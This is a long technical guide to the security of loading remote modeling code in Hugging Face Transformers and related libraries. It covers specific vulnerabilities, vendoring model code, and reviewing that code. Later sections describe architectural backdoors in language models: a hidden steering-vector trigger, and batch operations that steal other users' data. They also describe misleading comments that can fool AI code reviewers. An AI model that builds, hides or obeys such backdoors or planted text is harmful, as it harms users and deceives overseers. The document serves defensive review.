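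The lower score is fair for someone who knows how LMDeploy behaves. The flaw is more serious for an organization with a ban, because staff could not use LMDeploy without breaking the rule, and a check of launch commands would find no forbidden option to reject. GitLab's page listed no solution as of June 2026, but OSV's *CVE-2026-46517* (2026), updated in October, gives 0.13.0 as the fixed version. Checking a second database is worthwhile before concluding that a flaw has no fix.

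### A permitted model that changed later loads

An older bug in Transformers, which has no CVE number, let one approved model affect others. When a user turned the flag on and loaded a repository's custom class for an architecture the library already supported, the library registered that class in place of its own. Later loads of that architecture in the same running program then used the custom class, even with the flag off.

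Isotr0py (2025), a Transformers contributor, fixed this in pull request 38474 (a proposed code change), which was merged on June 5, 2025. Even without an attacker, a notebook that first tried an author's version of a model and then loaded a standard one could produce results from the wrong code, and nobody would have a reason to suspect it. Organizations that grant exceptions should run each excepted model in a separate process, so that anything it changes in the library's memory disappears when the process ends.

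### Files that arrived before consent

CVE-2026-80047 is less serious than the flaws above because it did not run any code. Some repositories include a custom text-generation procedure in a file called generate.py. Transformers copied this file into its cache folder before asking whether the user trusted the code, so the file stayed on the disk even if the user declined.

Published ranges of affected versions differ. On September 1, CERT/CC's *Hugging Face Transformers library writes remote code to disk prior to consent* (2026), a notice from a US center that coordinates vulnerability reports, gave the range as 4.49.0 through 5.8.1 and listed no patch. The data file CERT/CC updated on September 24 has the range to use, 4.57.0 through 5.16.1, and lists a fix in 5.17.0. In the 4.57 releases, an ordinary load was enough to write the file. From 5.0.0 on, the user also had to request custom generation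 explicitly.

Hugging Face disputes the flaw's severity and scores it at 4.3, while OSV's *CVE-2026-80047* (2026) still listed 7.8 in late October, a score based on complete loss of confidentiality and control. CERT/CC had warned that the library might later run a leftover file while loading a trusted model. Hugging Face replies that each cached file's path includes the commit identifier of its source repository, so files from two repositories can't share a location.

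Hugging Face has the better argument. The higher score is for code execution, which the advisory itself rules out, and nobody has published an example of the cache mix-up. An organization that wants to be sure can delete the cached modules without deleting the much larger weight files. The library rebuilds the modules when it needs them.

### Are these just ordinary bugs?

A supporter of a simple ban could reply that all software has bugs, that the maintainers fixed these quickly, and that the default setting still blocks the easiest attack. Much of this is right. None of the advisories reports a victim. The US cybersecurity agency CISA recorded no known exploitation in MITRE's *CVE-2025-66448*, the record of the first vLLM flaw, and only a demonstration in MITRE's *CVE-2026-44827*. (CISA made both assessments on the day of publication or soon after, so they can't rule out later attacks.)

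In autumn 2026, months after most of these flaws had become public, the attackers behind the fake Qwen2 models still relied on victims to enable the flag, so a ban remains worth having.

Fast patching is only a limited defense, though. The attention flaw was open for 187 days, and 178 of them had passed before Pluto Security reported it. An instant fix after the report would have shortened the exposure by only about 5%. The vLLM maintainers fixed two flaws but left another of the same kind in place, and users of Transformers were slow to install the repaired version.

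The bugs were ordinary, which is a reason to expect more of them. Each new architecture and each new feature for fetching components adds another place where the library has to enforce the flag. In April 2025, researchers disclosed a similar flaw in PyTorch, rated 9.8 out of 10 for severity, that let a crafted weight file run code even with PyTorch's safe mode on. An organization should assume that there is probably always some unreported way around the flag.

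### What a ban needs beside it

The cheapest addition is a list of minimum versions, which the build system can enforce. These are the lowest versions that contain the fixes described above:

| Software | Minimum version | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Transformers | 5.5.0 | Attention setting and LightGlue |
| Transformers, stricter | 5.17.0 | Also stops files from arriving before consent |
| Diffusers | 0.38.0 | All FaceHugger flaws |
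| vLLM | 0.18.0 | All three ignored refusals |
| LMDeploy | 0.13.0 | Remote code always on |

Someone has to maintain the list and raise the version numbers when new flaws appear. Reading release notes helps, because the CVE record for the attention flaw was published almost three months after the fix. The rule should cover containers and vendors' products as well as packages that staff install themselves.

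A second addition is to check a model's files before anything loads them. Pluto Security recommends rejecting settings files with unexpected fields that begin with an underscore. Many harmless models contain underscore fields such as _name_or_path, so the check needs a list of permitted names. It should also reject settings files that turn on trust_remote_code or contain a field that leads to another repository. For Diffusers models, the advisory on the None.py flaw suggests looking for stray Python files in the main folder and its component folders.

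The check has to cover the same files that the program later loads. If a tool inspects the repository on the hub and the server then downloads it again, an attacker can change the repository in between, as in the Diffusers race. It's safer to download one exact version, check that copy and load from it.

Such checks mainly catch known tricks. Before Pluto Security's report, few reviewers would have had reason to question an internal attention setting. Isolation takes work to set up, and the main argument for it is that, unlike the other additions, it doesn't depend on knowing the flaw in advance. Pluto Security advises loading models in containers that hold no credentials, can't open outbound connections and can access very few files.

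Cutting off the network requires one process to download the files and another, without network access, to load them. This would have stopped the attention attack, because the second process could not have reached the repository that held the hostile package. It would not have stopped a hostile component already in a local Diffusers folder from running, but that code would have had no passwords to steal and no way to send data out.

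Hugging Face also mentions a setting, HF_HUB_OFFLINE=1, that restricts its libraries to files already on the machine. This helps prevent accidental downloads, but hostile code that is already running can still open its own connection, so the container or firewall has to block network access.

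## Copying modeling code into an in-house repository

An organization that bans the remote-code flag can still run a model whose architecture Transformers lacks by copying the model author's Python code into its own software. Developers call this vendoring. The modeling code then comes from an installed package, so the model loads with the flag off.

The model sgugger/custom-resnet50d is a good one to practice on. It is a small image classifier that Hugging Face uses in its documentation to demonstrate custom models. The same steps work for a language model such as DeepSeek-R1, which has more code and also needs a tokenizer to split text into tokens.

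### Collecting the files

The team first chooses a commit, which is one exact version of the repository. Hugging Face's loading guide gives commit ed94a7c6247d8aedce4647f00f20de6875b5b292 for this model. Downloading the files does not run them.

Hugging Face's guide for authors shows the two Python files involved: configuration_resnet.py, which defines the settings class ResnetConfig, and modeling_resnet.py, which defines the network. The team also copies config.json and the weights. Other models may have more Python files for the tokenizer or text generation.

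The team next has to trace the code's imports. modeling_resnet.py imports ResnetConfig from the configuration file beside it and three classes from timm, a separate library of image models. The model's forward method only passes the images to timm's ResNet, so nearly all of the computation is in timm. A team that copies the two files also has to pin the version of timm or copy timm's ResNet code. If an auto_map entry points to a second repository, the team needs the Python code from there too, at a pinned commit.

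The library's own search for imports can miss files and packages that the model uses. Hugging Face's source code from July 2026 finds neighboring files with a text pattern that matches `from .helper import Block` but not `from . import helper`. When it checks for outside packages, it skips every import inside a try block. Authors often import optional packages there, such as one with a faster attention routine, and include a slower fallback. On a machine that lacks the package, the model then loads without an error but runs different code than it did on the author's machine, so somebody should list these packages by hand.

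Copying from the repository is also better than copying from a folder created with save_pretrained, the library's function for saving a model. That function copies each file without its subfolder path, so if two subfolders each contained a utils.py, one file would overwrite the other. *Interest in preprocessing utilities for multifile model uploads* (2026), a forum post, lists 14 problems and fixes involving custom code since 2022, including models saved without their Python files. Its author is not a Transformers maintainer, but most entries refer to numbered public issues.

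Some import lines need rewriting. Code adapted from one of the library's own files may still contain lines such as `from ...activations import ACT2FN`, which refer to a folder further up. These have to become `from transformers.activations import ACT2FN`. A line such as `from .configuration_resnet import ResnetConfig` refers to a file in the same folder and keeps working if both files move together.

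### Recording where the code came from

The copy should include a short record, kept in the same folder. This one uses invented names and dates:

```
Source:     sgugger/custom-resnet50d on Hugging Face
Commit:     ed94a7c6247d8aedce4647f00f20de6875b5b292
Files:      configuration_resnet.py, modeling_resnet.py
            (SHA-256 of each original in ORIGINALS.txt)
Changes:    model_type renamed; no other edits
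Needs:      timm (exact version in pyproject.toml)
License:    texts for code, weights and timm in LICENSES/
Owner:      vision platform team
Tested on:  Transformers 5.22.2
Recheck:    at every Transformers upgrade, and by March 31, 2027
```

Reid, Jahanshahi and Mockus (2022) warn in *The Extent of Orphan Vulnerabilities from Code Reuse in Open Source Software* that license terms can get lost when developers copy code, so that later users violate them without knowing. A model's code and weights can also have different licenses.

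The team should commit the author's files unchanged and make its own edits in a second commit, so that anyone can see what the organization changed.

### Registering the classes

Transformers chooses a class by the `model_type` in `config.json`. Hugging Face's guide requires a custom model to use a type that isn't already in the library, but its own example uses "resnet", the type of the built-in ResNet. This causes no trouble with `trust_remote_code` on, because `auto_map` points to the author's class.

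Once the team removes auto_map, the same settings file leads to the library's ResNet. Its layers have different names, so the stored weights do not fit, and the library fills the gaps with random numbers. It prints a warning, but the program may carry on and return nonsense. The copy therefore needs its own name, both in the class and in the stored config.json. After that, the registration is short:

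```python
from transformers import AutoConfig, AutoModel, AutoModelForImageClassification
from acme_models.resnet50d.configuration_resnet import ResnetConfig
from acme_models.resnet50d.modeling_resnet import (
    ResnetModel, ResnetModelForImageClassification)

AutoConfig.register("acme_resnet50d", ResnetConfig)
AutoModel.register(ResnetConfig, ResnetModel)
AutoModelForImageClassification.register(
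    ResnetConfig, ResnetModelForImageClassification)

model = AutoModelForImageClassification.from_pretrained(
    "/models/resnet50d", trust_remote_code=False)
```

AutoConfig.register rejects a name that the library already uses unless the call includes exist_ok=True. That option is dangerous here because the copied class would replace the built-in one for every ResNet that the process loads afterwards.

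The guide also describes register_for_auto_class, a method meant for authors who publish their code. An internal package shouldn't call it, because it makes save_pretrained write the Python files and the auto_map entry into every new checkpoint, and each fine-tuned model would again contain remote code.

Removing auto_map from the stored settings matters on machines without the internal package, where a leftover entry would let someone run the author's code by turning on trust_remote_code. Without the entry, loading stops with an error about an unknown model type. Where the package has registered its class, Hugging Face's loading code prefers that class even when the flag is on. For a language model, the team also has to check tokenizer_config.json. It should keep the original settings files for when the library supports the architecture.

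A team that uses the model only in its own scripts can skip registration and call from_pretrained on the imported class. Tools that load the model through the library's generic classes need registration.

### Comparing the copy with the original

To check the copy, the team has to run the original once with the flag on, and should do so on an isolated machine without credentials or network access. The original and the copy should run in separate processes so that classes registered by one cannot affect the other. Both need the same weights, inputs, library versions and number format.

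The first check is whether all the weights loaded into the model. Calling `from_pretrained` with `output_loading_info=True` also returns the names of missing and unexpected weights, and both lists should be empty. However, some models compute certain values at startup, such as a table of text positions, instead of storing them with the weights. If the copied code computes these values wrongly, both lists will still be empty.

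The team therefore also has to compare the two versions' outputs. Hugging Face's guide doesn't set a tolerance. If the team changed only import lines and the model's name, both versions perform the same operations in the same order. In 32-bit arithmetic on the same processor, with the same number of threads, the outputs should be identical. The team needs to explain any difference before using the package.

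Zero is too strict if the team rewrote some of the mathematics or if the two versions use different GPU routines. A reasonable starting point is then the default of PyTorch's comparison function, torch.testing.assert_close. For 32-bit numbers it accepts an output $a$ in place of the reference $b$ if

$$|a-b| \le 10^{-5} + 1.3 \times 10^{-6}\,|b|$$

For an output of 10, the default tolerance allows a difference of about 0.00002 in 32-bit precision and about 0.16 in bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in language models. The larger tolerance could hide a real mistake, so it makes sense to compare in 32-bit first, even if the model will later run in bfloat16.

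The inputs should cover the different paths through the code. For the image classifier, that means single images and batches, in several sizes. For a language model, it means long prompts, padded batches, and generation with and without the cache of earlier results. If the team plans to train the model further, it should also compare one training step.

A successful comparison shows that the copy behaves like the original on the tested inputs. Malicious code would also pass if copied faithfully, so somebody still has to read the files before release. The team should save the inputs and the original's outputs so that later tests can use them without running remote code again.

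### Why a copy in a model folder still needs the flag

Downloading the whole repository to a shared drive and loading the model from there does not make the code count as in-house, though people often assume it does. The library treats a model as having custom code if it finds an auto_map entry, wherever the folder is. It has a separate error message for local folders, with an instruction to inspect the files at that path. Under a flat ban, the model will not load. Users may then be tempted to set the flag to True, which defeats the purpose of the copy.

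Since Hugging Face's June 2026 change, the same applies to custom text-generation scripts. A team that used to run one from a local folder can move the script's function into its internal package and pass it directly to the generate method.

### Four variants

An installed package is the simplest form of vendoring, but it doesn't suit every tool.

| Variant | Flag | Best suited to | Main burden |
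|---|---|---|---|
| Internal package | Off | The organization's own programs | Testing against new library releases |
| Reviewed fork on a mirror | On | Tools that cannot import a package | An exception to the ban and a network block |
| vLLM plugin | Off | Serving many users | Adapting the model to vLLM |
| Recorded patches | Off | Models close to one in the library | Regenerating and reviewing at each upgrade |

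Registration in an internal package lasts only as long as the process, so every program has to import the package before it loads the model. Third-party tools often don't import it.

With a reviewed fork, the team keeps the author's repository intact, including the Python code, on an internal server where only reviewers can change it. Users can keep the usual loading call, but they need to set the flag, which applies to any server. If a laptop's settings point to the public hub, the same call will run whatever code the public repository contains that day. Like any internal mirror, this variant therefore depends on the network block.

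vLLM has a plugin system for adding architectures without changing its own code. The team's package names a function under the heading vllm.general_plugins in its packaging file, and vLLM calls the function at startup, as *How to Build a vLLM Plugin* explains. The function passes the architecture's name and the location of its class to ModelRegistry.register_model. According to vLLM's *Plugin System*, every process that vLLM creates has to load the plugin, and some may call the function more than once, so repeated calls must do no harm.

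A developer in the vLLM forum thread *Registering with Transformers Auto Classes for out-of-tree models* had registered a configuration class in the main program, but the registration did not carry over to the worker processes. The recommended solution is to call AutoConfig.register in the plugin's function as well. Another developer's plugin failed because package names conflicted. Giving the outer project folder a different name from the package inside it helps avoid this.

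Any installed package can declare a plugin, so a production server should use the VLLM_PLUGINS setting to load only approved ones. The class also has to fit vLLM's own interface, which usually means rewriting the author's file. A copy edited this much will rarely match the original exactly, so the output comparison matters more. For smaller changes, vLLM (2025) describes a package of patches that each replace one class or snippet, specify a minimum vLLM version and stay inactive until enabled in a model's settings.

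The fourth variant records only the differences from code the library already has. VeOmni, a framework for training large models, does this with a tool described in *Modeling Code Generation (patchgen)*. A developer writes a file that names a Transformers module and lists the classes, functions or methods to replace, with a reason for each. The tool reads the module's source without running it and writes a complete modeling file with the replacements in place. The file for the Qwen3 language model is about 600 lines. The tool can also save a list of the file's differences from the original.

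An automatic check regenerates the file whenever someone proposes a relevant change, and fails if the result differs from the stored version, so nobody can edit the file by hand unnoticed. When the library fixes a bug outside the replaced parts, the next regeneration picks up the fix, which an ordinary copy would miss.

Patchgen can't supply an architecture that Transformers lacks, and complex patches may still need manual adjustment. But it reads any Python module it can find on the machine, so a team could probably run it on its own unmodified copy of an author's file and keep the team's changes separate from the author's code.

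### Keeping the copy working

A vendored model still depends on Transformers because its classes build on the library's base classes, which change often. Hugging Face's *release notes* (2026) for version 5.0.0, from January, report 1,200 code changes since the previous minor release and the removal of many outdated functions. In *pypi transformers 5.0.0*, Hugging Face announced that it would publish minor releases every week instead of every five weeks. The library reached version 5.22.0 on October 29, an average of about one minor release every 12 or 13 days.

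Releasebot's *transformers Updates & Release Notes* (2026), a copy of the library's announcements, shows how library updates can break custom code or require changes to it. A patch from October 29 has the comment "We broke remote code loading in vllm, this fixes it sorry everyone!" The fault occurred while Python was creating configuration classes that set rope_scaling, an option for handling long texts. A copy of such a class in an in-house repository would presumably have failed too, since the fault was in the library. Version 5.21.0, released three days earlier, required changes to custom plans for splitting a model across several GPUs.

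Remote code breaks in the same way. In January 2026, Hugging Face's *Fix tokenizer auto_map being ignored for custom models* fixed a change that had made the library ignore some authors' tokenizers. When an author adapts a repository to a new release, everyone who loads it benefits, but the owner of a private copy has to repeat the work.

The internal package should therefore declare which Transformers versions it works with, and an automatic test should compare its outputs with the saved reference on each new release. Staying on an old version to avoid this work is unsafe because it misses security fixes. For example, Releasebot's *Hugging Face Release Notes* (2026) lists a November 6 patch that tightened restrictions on chat templates, which attackers have already used to carry code.

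VeOmni is an example of this conflict. Its *Transformers v5 Notes* list 5.2.0 as the only supported version, which is older than the fixes for the LightGlue and attention-setting flaws. The patchgen guide has an example based on 5.9.0, so the project has probably moved to a later version since.

Fixes can come from two places, the author's repository and Transformers. The copy's owner should watch for new commits to the author's Python files and decide whether each one matters. Transformers may add the architecture under the author's original name. A team that registered its copy under a private name gets no warning when this happens, so the owner has to check the release notes for new architectures.

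Duplicate copies add to this work. Two teams may vendor the same model without knowing of each other, and one may fix a bug that remains in the other's copy. If both copies use the same class names, the library's registration check may not detect a mix-up, because it compares the name of the configuration class and not its contents. A single internal package for all vendored models, with one owner per model, reduces the risk. The organization can also search its repositories for files with the same hash as the author's original, though this misses edited copies.

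### How long copied code keeps known flaws

The largest relevant study is *Large Scale Study of Orphan Vulnerabilities in the Software Supply Chain* by Reid, Rahkema and Walden (2023). They started with 3,615 publicly recorded security flaws, each of which the original project had fixed by changing a single file. They searched for copies of the vulnerable files in World of Code, a collection of 173 million open-source repositories.

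One study found 3,044,644 copies of flawed code in about 719,000 projects. Only 3.3% of the copies had later received the original project's fix. Another 2.3% had changed in some other way, which may or may not have removed the flaw, and the remaining 94.4% had never changed.

When a copy was fixed, the fix took 459 days on average. Half of the fixes came within 80 days, but a quarter took more than 560. These times exclude copies that nobody had fixed, so they understate how long a typical flaw survives. Even in popular projects, those with at least 100 GitHub stars, half of the flaws remained for more than three years.

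The 3.3% figure probably makes copying look worse than it is for a well-run organization. Most of the projects were tiny or abandoned; 71% had a single author, and the median project was active for one month. The repositories also come from a late 2021 snapshot, but the list of flaws runs to November 2022, so copies of flaws that the original projects fixed in 2022 could not count as repaired. The researchers also treated every earlier version of a file as vulnerable, although some may predate the flaw.

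In their earlier study, Reid, Jahanshahi and Mockus looked more closely at four flaws in the image library libpng, the encryption library OpenSSL and a compression package. Dependabot, GitHub's tool for reporting vulnerable dependencies, did not flag these flaws in any of the thousands of affected projects that were not forks of the originals. Such tools read lists of installed packages, which don't include copied files. In *Beyond Dependencies*, Jahanshahi, Reid and Mockus (2024) likewise conclude that systematic support for copied code appears to be entirely missing.

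When Reid and colleagues reported the flaw to popular projects with a published security contact, two-thirds replied, and half of the projects had fixed it a month later. In the earlier study, however, only a small share of maintainers accepted a ready-made patch.

The percentages do not apply directly to modeling code, because almost two-thirds of the copies were in C and only 0.6% were Python files. Projects written mainly in Python had fixed 9.1% of their copied flaws, better than average but still low. A company that copies the code for five models and names an owner for each should do much better than an abandoned hobby project.

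The reason for the neglect does apply to modeling code, and may be stronger there. The flaws in the study were all listed in a public database, but a mistake in an author's attention code usually won't be, because it makes answers worse without opening a security hole. The author may correct it in a commit with a one-line message, and an organization with a private copy will learn of it only if the copy's owner reads the commit history.

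## Reviewing modeling code

A reviewer of modeling code has to check that the code does nothing besides arithmetic on tensors (arrays of numbers) and reading the files it needs, and that it performs the computation given in the model's description. The first check is easier, because stealing a password or starting a program takes particular kinds of commands that a reviewer can look for, whereas a wrong or malicious formula looks much like a correct one.

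### What to read, and in what order

The reviewer first needs a complete list of the files that affect what runs. *LLM-jp-4のtrust_remote_codeを固定して監査する*, an August 2026 guide by the Japanese engineer hironakamura_ai to auditing one such model, lists four kinds: Python files, chat templates (.jinja files), config.json and tokenizer_config.json. A short script collects their names before anyone downloads the weights. The list should also include any C++ or CUDA source code that the Python files compile during loading, and any other repository that an auto_map entry points to.

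The table gives a reading order. It starts with the code that runs earliest and ends with the part that takes longest.

| Step | What to look for | Harmless example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Code that runs on import | Statements outside functions, but also decorators, default arguments and class bodies | Setting up a logger |
| 2. Imports | Packages the model should not need, misspelled names, imports hidden inside functions | torch, transformers |
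| 3. File, network and process calls | open, os, subprocess, socket, requests, urllib | A tokenizer reading its vocabulary |
| 4. Dynamic execution | eval, exec, importlib, long encoded strings, compiling other code | Picking an activation function from a fixed list |
| 5. Unsafe deserialization | pickle, joblib, torch.load with weights_only=False, numpy.load with allow_pickle=True | Rare in modeling code |
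| 6. Nested model loading | from_pretrained, torch.hub.load, downloads from a hub | Building a sub-model from settings alone |
| 7. The forward pass | Unexplained conditions, constants and stored vectors | Finding the positions reserved for an image |

Code that runs on import is the first thing to review because an attacker needs only the import to happen. *Free Hugs*, an article about Hugging Face by the security company Checkmarx, demonstrates this with a configuration that names a nonexistent tokenizer class. The library imports the Python file to look for the class, and the file's commands run before the search fails. In another of the article's examples, the model is genuine and only the tokenizer is malicious, so a reviewer who reads just the modeling file would miss the malicious code.

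Malicious Python packages follow the same pattern. *CHASE* (Toda and Mori, 2026) cites an earlier finding that 87.6% of malicious packages on PyPI, the public index of Python packages, run their harmful code on installation or import. The figure doesn't cover model repositories, but attackers who use them have the same reason to run harmful code early.

Nested loading needs care because modeling code that loads another model may set the remote-code flag for a different repository. Checkmarx lists ways to make a true value look false. Python treats the word "False" in quotation marks as true, so a reviewer should accept only a plain False. A long run of spaces can push the end of a line off the screen, so the reviewer should also turn on line wrapping. Highlighting non-English characters helps too, since a Cyrillic letter can look exactly like a Latin one.

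A text search for the names in the table finds ordinary cases, but it can miss code that assembles a function's name from pieces and then looks it up. Any line that does this deserves the same suspicion as eval. If a modeling file contains a command the model does not need, the simplest response is to delete it from the in-house copy and repeat the output comparison, even if no one can prove the author meant harm.

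For the second question, the reviewer compares the forward pass with the model's paper or documentation. For DeepSeek-V3, for example, the code should build 61 layers and send each token to eight of 256 experts. Some properties are easier to test than to check by reading. In a language model that generates text from left to right, changing the last word of a prompt should not change the outputs at any earlier position. If it does, the code is wrongly letting those outputs depend on later text.

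### Comparing the file with its nearest relative

Few authors write a modeling file from nothing. Most start from an architecture that Transformers already has and change parts of it, so a comparison can tell the reviewer which lines are new. DeepSeek's modeling file, for instance, has much in common with the library's file for Llama. These commands compare the two:

```
sed 's/DeepseekV3/Llama/g' modeling_deepseek.py > author.py
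cp transformers/src/transformers/models/llama/modeling_llama.py library.py
ruff format author.py library.py
git diff --no-index --stat library.py author.py
```

The first line gives both files the same class names and the third gives them the same layout, so differences in naming and formatting don't appear as changes. The last line prints the number of changed lines, or the lines themselves if `--stat` is left out. The library file should come from the release the author started with, which `config.json` often records under `transformers_version`. A newer release would add differences the author didn't make.

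Comparing a modeling file with a clean version can greatly reduce how much code a reviewer has to read. *Architectural Backdoors in Vision-Language Model Supply Chains via Representation Steering* (Briglia, Maljkovic et al., 2026) describes a hidden trigger added to the file that defines Qwen3-VL, an Alibaba model that handles images and text. The trigger amounted to about 1 to 1.5% of the file, so if the file had 1,500 lines, the comparison would leave 15 to 23 of them to examine.

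A new architecture will differ from its nearest relative in far more places than that, and an attacker has good reason to hide the trigger among the new parts. Matching lines can also be unsafe. If the author imports a function of the same name from somewhere else, every line that calls it looks unchanged but does something different, so the reviewer should read all the imports, including those that match.

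### What static-analysis tools find

Static-analysis tools search code for suspicious patterns without running it. Siddiq and colleagues ran four of them on the files that could execute during loading. The table shows the results for the 36,697 Hugging Face repositories with custom code.

| Tool | Repositories flagged | Most common finding | Share of the tool's findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bandit | 7.70% | Assert statement | 78.16% |
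| Semgrep | 4.60% | NumPy used inside a PyTorch model | 42.29% |
| CodeQL | 5.16% | Timing attack against a secret | 98.48% |
| YARA | 6.98% | Marker of a 3D file format | 82.54% |

Most of these alerts have little to do with danger. An assert statement stops the program if a condition is false, and developers use it in modeling code to check that arrays have the right shape. Using NumPy, a library for numerical arrays, inside a PyTorch model is mainly a speed problem. YARA searches for known byte patterns, and its most frequent match identified a file type. The next two, at 4.2% each, were signs of code that checks for a particular kind of virtual machine. Malware does this to avoid being studied, but some ordinary software does it too.

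CodeQL's main alert, for comparisons whose duration could reveal a secret such as a password, fired 34,132 times. Siddiq and colleagues interpret this as a sign of weak security habits. A simpler explanation is that "token" usually means a login credential in security software but a fragment of text in a language model, and tools that rely on variable names can easily confuse the two. The same confusion probably accounts for many of Bandit's 10,097 warnings about hard-coded passwords.

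The results from OpenMMLab are another reason to doubt that these percentages measure risk. Its maintainers review every contribution, yet Bandit flagged 12 of its 16 repositories, a far higher share than on Hugging Face. The largest category of findings in OpenMMLab consisted of 848 assert statements.

Some alerts are useful. Bandit reported 3,803 downloads from Hugging Face that did not name a fixed version, and Semgrep found 494 uses of eval and 1,557 uses of pickle with PyTorch. These correspond to steps 4 to 6 of the checklist. But Bandit also produced about 20 assert warnings for every unpinned download, so a reviewer who leaves the default rules on may stop reading before reaching a useful alert. It's better to switch off the rules for asserts, timing and passwords. It also helps to run the tools on the library's own Llama file, because an alert that appears in both files is probably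 not about anything the author added.

Even a useful alert only identifies where the reviewer should look. A call to pickle may be in a conversion function that nobody uses, or it may open a file from the internet every time the model loads.

A clean scan proves even less. The fake Qwen2 models passed Hugging Face's scanners. ClamAV, PickleScan, ModelScan and ModelAudit reported nothing in the code that runs at load time, but they mostly examine weight files. Siddiq and colleagues also acknowledge that their tracing can miss code that Python imports or generates while running, and a careful attacker would hide malicious code there. None of these tools can recognize that a formula is wrong.

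### AI models as reviewers

Language models can read code for meaning, which pattern matching cannot. The best measurements of how well this works come from malicious packages on PyPI, and the results depend heavily on the model's setup.

*An Evaluation of Large Language Models for Detection of Malicious Python Packages* (Ryan, Khalil and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models with five styles of prompt and up to three temperature settings, which control how random the answers are. The models missed more than half of the malicious files in only 1.6% of the combinations of model, prompt and temperature. False alarms were the bigger problem, because most of the files a model flagged were harmless in 51% of the combinations.

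The best model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, made almost no mistakes. Others were erratic. With one prompt style, Qwen3 Coder scored zero at the lowest temperature and got a perfect score at the highest. The sample had only 103 files, 10 of them malicious, so missing one malicious file lowers the detection rate by 10 percentage points. The tested models are also well behind the strongest ones of late 2026, which probably make fewer errors.

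The models were worse at explaining what made a package malicious. They named at least one correct sign in 92% of responses, but gave a complete list with no errors in only 0.3%. They missed 97% of the places where code chose a module to import while running, and about three-quarters of the packages whose names imitated a popular package's name, since recognizing these requires knowing which packages are popular. A person should check steps 2 and 4 of the list whatever the model concludes. Ryan and colleagues recommend using language models to pick out suspicious packages for human review.

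Toda and Mori built CHASE, a more elaborate system that did much better. One model plans the investigation, and two others decode hidden text and look up web addresses. Ordinary software does the steps at which language models are unreliable, such as decryption. On 500 malicious and 2,500 harmless packages, CHASE caught 98.4% of the malware and falsely flagged two harmless packages (0.08%). It took a median of 4.5 minutes per package, using models small enough to run on one GPU.

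These error rates matter differently to a hub and to a company. Suppose a hub checks 10,000 uploads, of which 10 are malicious. At CHASE's rates, it would catch nearly all 10 and wrongly accuse about eight authors. A company that reviews ten models a year would hardly ever see a false alarm, and each would require only a second look. It should therefore choose the setup that misses the least malicious code, even if that setup flags harmless code somewhat more often.

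The models in such tests may have seen the malware during training. *MalTotal* (2026), which describes another detector built on language models, addresses this by testing on 260 malicious packages released after January 2025, all newer than the models it used. Detection remained strong on these packages.

It is less clear how well the results apply to modeling code. In Ryan and colleagues' dataset, the malicious packages had a median of 36 lines, and none of the harmless ones had more than 260. Modeling files are often several times longer, and the study found that longer packages were harder to analyze. Toda and Mori gave CHASE only the files that run on installation or import. Neither study tested code whose only fault was a hidden condition in the model's mathematics.

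An attacker can also put text in the code to mislead an AI reviewer. *ALIBI* (2026) found that misleading comments in source code can cause AI vulnerability detectors, including advanced multi-agent systems, to overlook flaws. Comments do not affect what Python runs, so a team can remove them and repeat the review. If the verdict changes, somebody should read the comments. The team should still do the first review, because honest comments can help a model understand the code. Removing comments also does not remove misleading names or strings.

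The AI reviewer should have no credentials and no permission to approve anything, in case it follows planted instructions. It helps to ask the reviewer for a list of every line that touches a file, a network, another program or another model, with a reason for each. A person can check that list against the code much more easily than they can check a verdict of "safe".

### Hidden triggers in the computation

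An architectural backdoor is a hidden trigger built into the model's computation. It opens no files and contacts no servers, so a reviewer who stops at step 6 will not find it. *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks* (Bober-Irizar, Shumailov and colleagues, 2022) introduced the idea and showed that such a backdoor can survive retraining the model from scratch, because retraining changes the weights and the trigger is in the code. *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning*, a 2025 survey, adds that fine-tuning alone will not remove it, so a company that trains a downloaded model further on its own documents keeps the backdoor.

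The version by Briglia and colleagues is simple. At one layer, the altered code replaces the model's internal representation $h$ with

$$\tilde{h} = h + T(x)\,s$$

Here $T(x)$ is 1 if the input $x$ contains the trigger, such as a particular word, and 0 otherwise. The vector $s$ pushes the model toward some behavior. The attacker finds $s$ by running two sets of prompts through the model, one with the behavior and one without, and subtracting the second set's average representation from the first's. Without the trigger, the added term is zero, so the model passes ordinary tests.

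Qwen3-VL refused all the questions in two test sets when the input contained the trigger. In other experiments, Qwen3-VL and another model classified all the harmful images as harmless. Their accuracy on inputs without the trigger did not change.

Briglia and colleagues then tested whether people could find the backdoor by reading the code. They gave 14 machine learning practitioners a clean and an altered file for each of two models, Qwen3-VL and the older BLIP, and 15 minutes to say which version they preferred. Nobody raised a security concern. Eight preferred the altered Qwen3-VL file and ten the altered BLIP file. The researchers then told the participants that there might be a backdoor, described in general terms how it would work, and gave them five more minutes. One of the 14 found it in Qwen3-VL, and no one found it in BLIP. Several people marked harmless code as suspicious.

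The result is a good reason not to rely on a quick read, but it is weak evidence about careful review. Eleven of the participants were students, and 20 minutes is very short for four modeling files. The participants also had the clean version beside the altered one. If the files otherwise matched, a text comparison would have shown the altered lines within seconds. Real reviewers usually have more time, but no clean version of a new architecture to compare against.

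In the forward pass, the reviewer should account for:

- every use of the raw input other than the normal lookup that turns tokens into vectors
- every constant or stored vector that the model's description does not mention
- every operation that combines different users' requests.

The first item will also match some harmless code. Models that handle images routinely compare tokens with a fixed number to find where the image belongs, and a trigger detector can look very similar, so the reviewer needs to trace how the code uses the result of each comparison.

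The third item comes from a more dangerous kind of backdoor. To use hardware efficiently, servers often process several users' requests in one batch. Küchler, Petrov and colleagues (2025), in *Architectural Backdoors for Within-Batch Data Stealing and Model Inference Manipulation*, showed that a few added operations can copy data between these requests. An attacker who sends the trigger can receive another user's answer or replace it. The researchers also made three language models repeat the victim's question in the answer, in at least 88% of tests on each model once they had chosen the best layer. The attacker cannot choose whose request lands in the same batch, so targeting a particular person is hard.

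Küchler and colleagues also built a checker that can prove that a model does not have this kind of leak. It labels each user's input, follows the labels through every operation, and reports any output that carries another user's label. They tried it on 1,680 model files in ONNX, a format that stores the computation as a fixed graph of operations. The checker proved 361 files free of the leak, found leaks in 269, and reached neither result for the other 1,050. The leaks were accidental and came from a compression step that used the largest and smallest values across the whole batch. The checker needs fixed array sizes and a rule for every operation, and it does not work on models that run directly as Python. Each proof holds only for the input sizes tested.

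Any team can run a rougher test by sending the same input alone and then in batches with different other inputs. The outputs should match apart from small rounding differences. A larger difference means that requests in a batch affect each other, which happens in some mixture-of-experts designs even without an attacker. The test will not reveal a leak that occurs only in response to a secret trigger.

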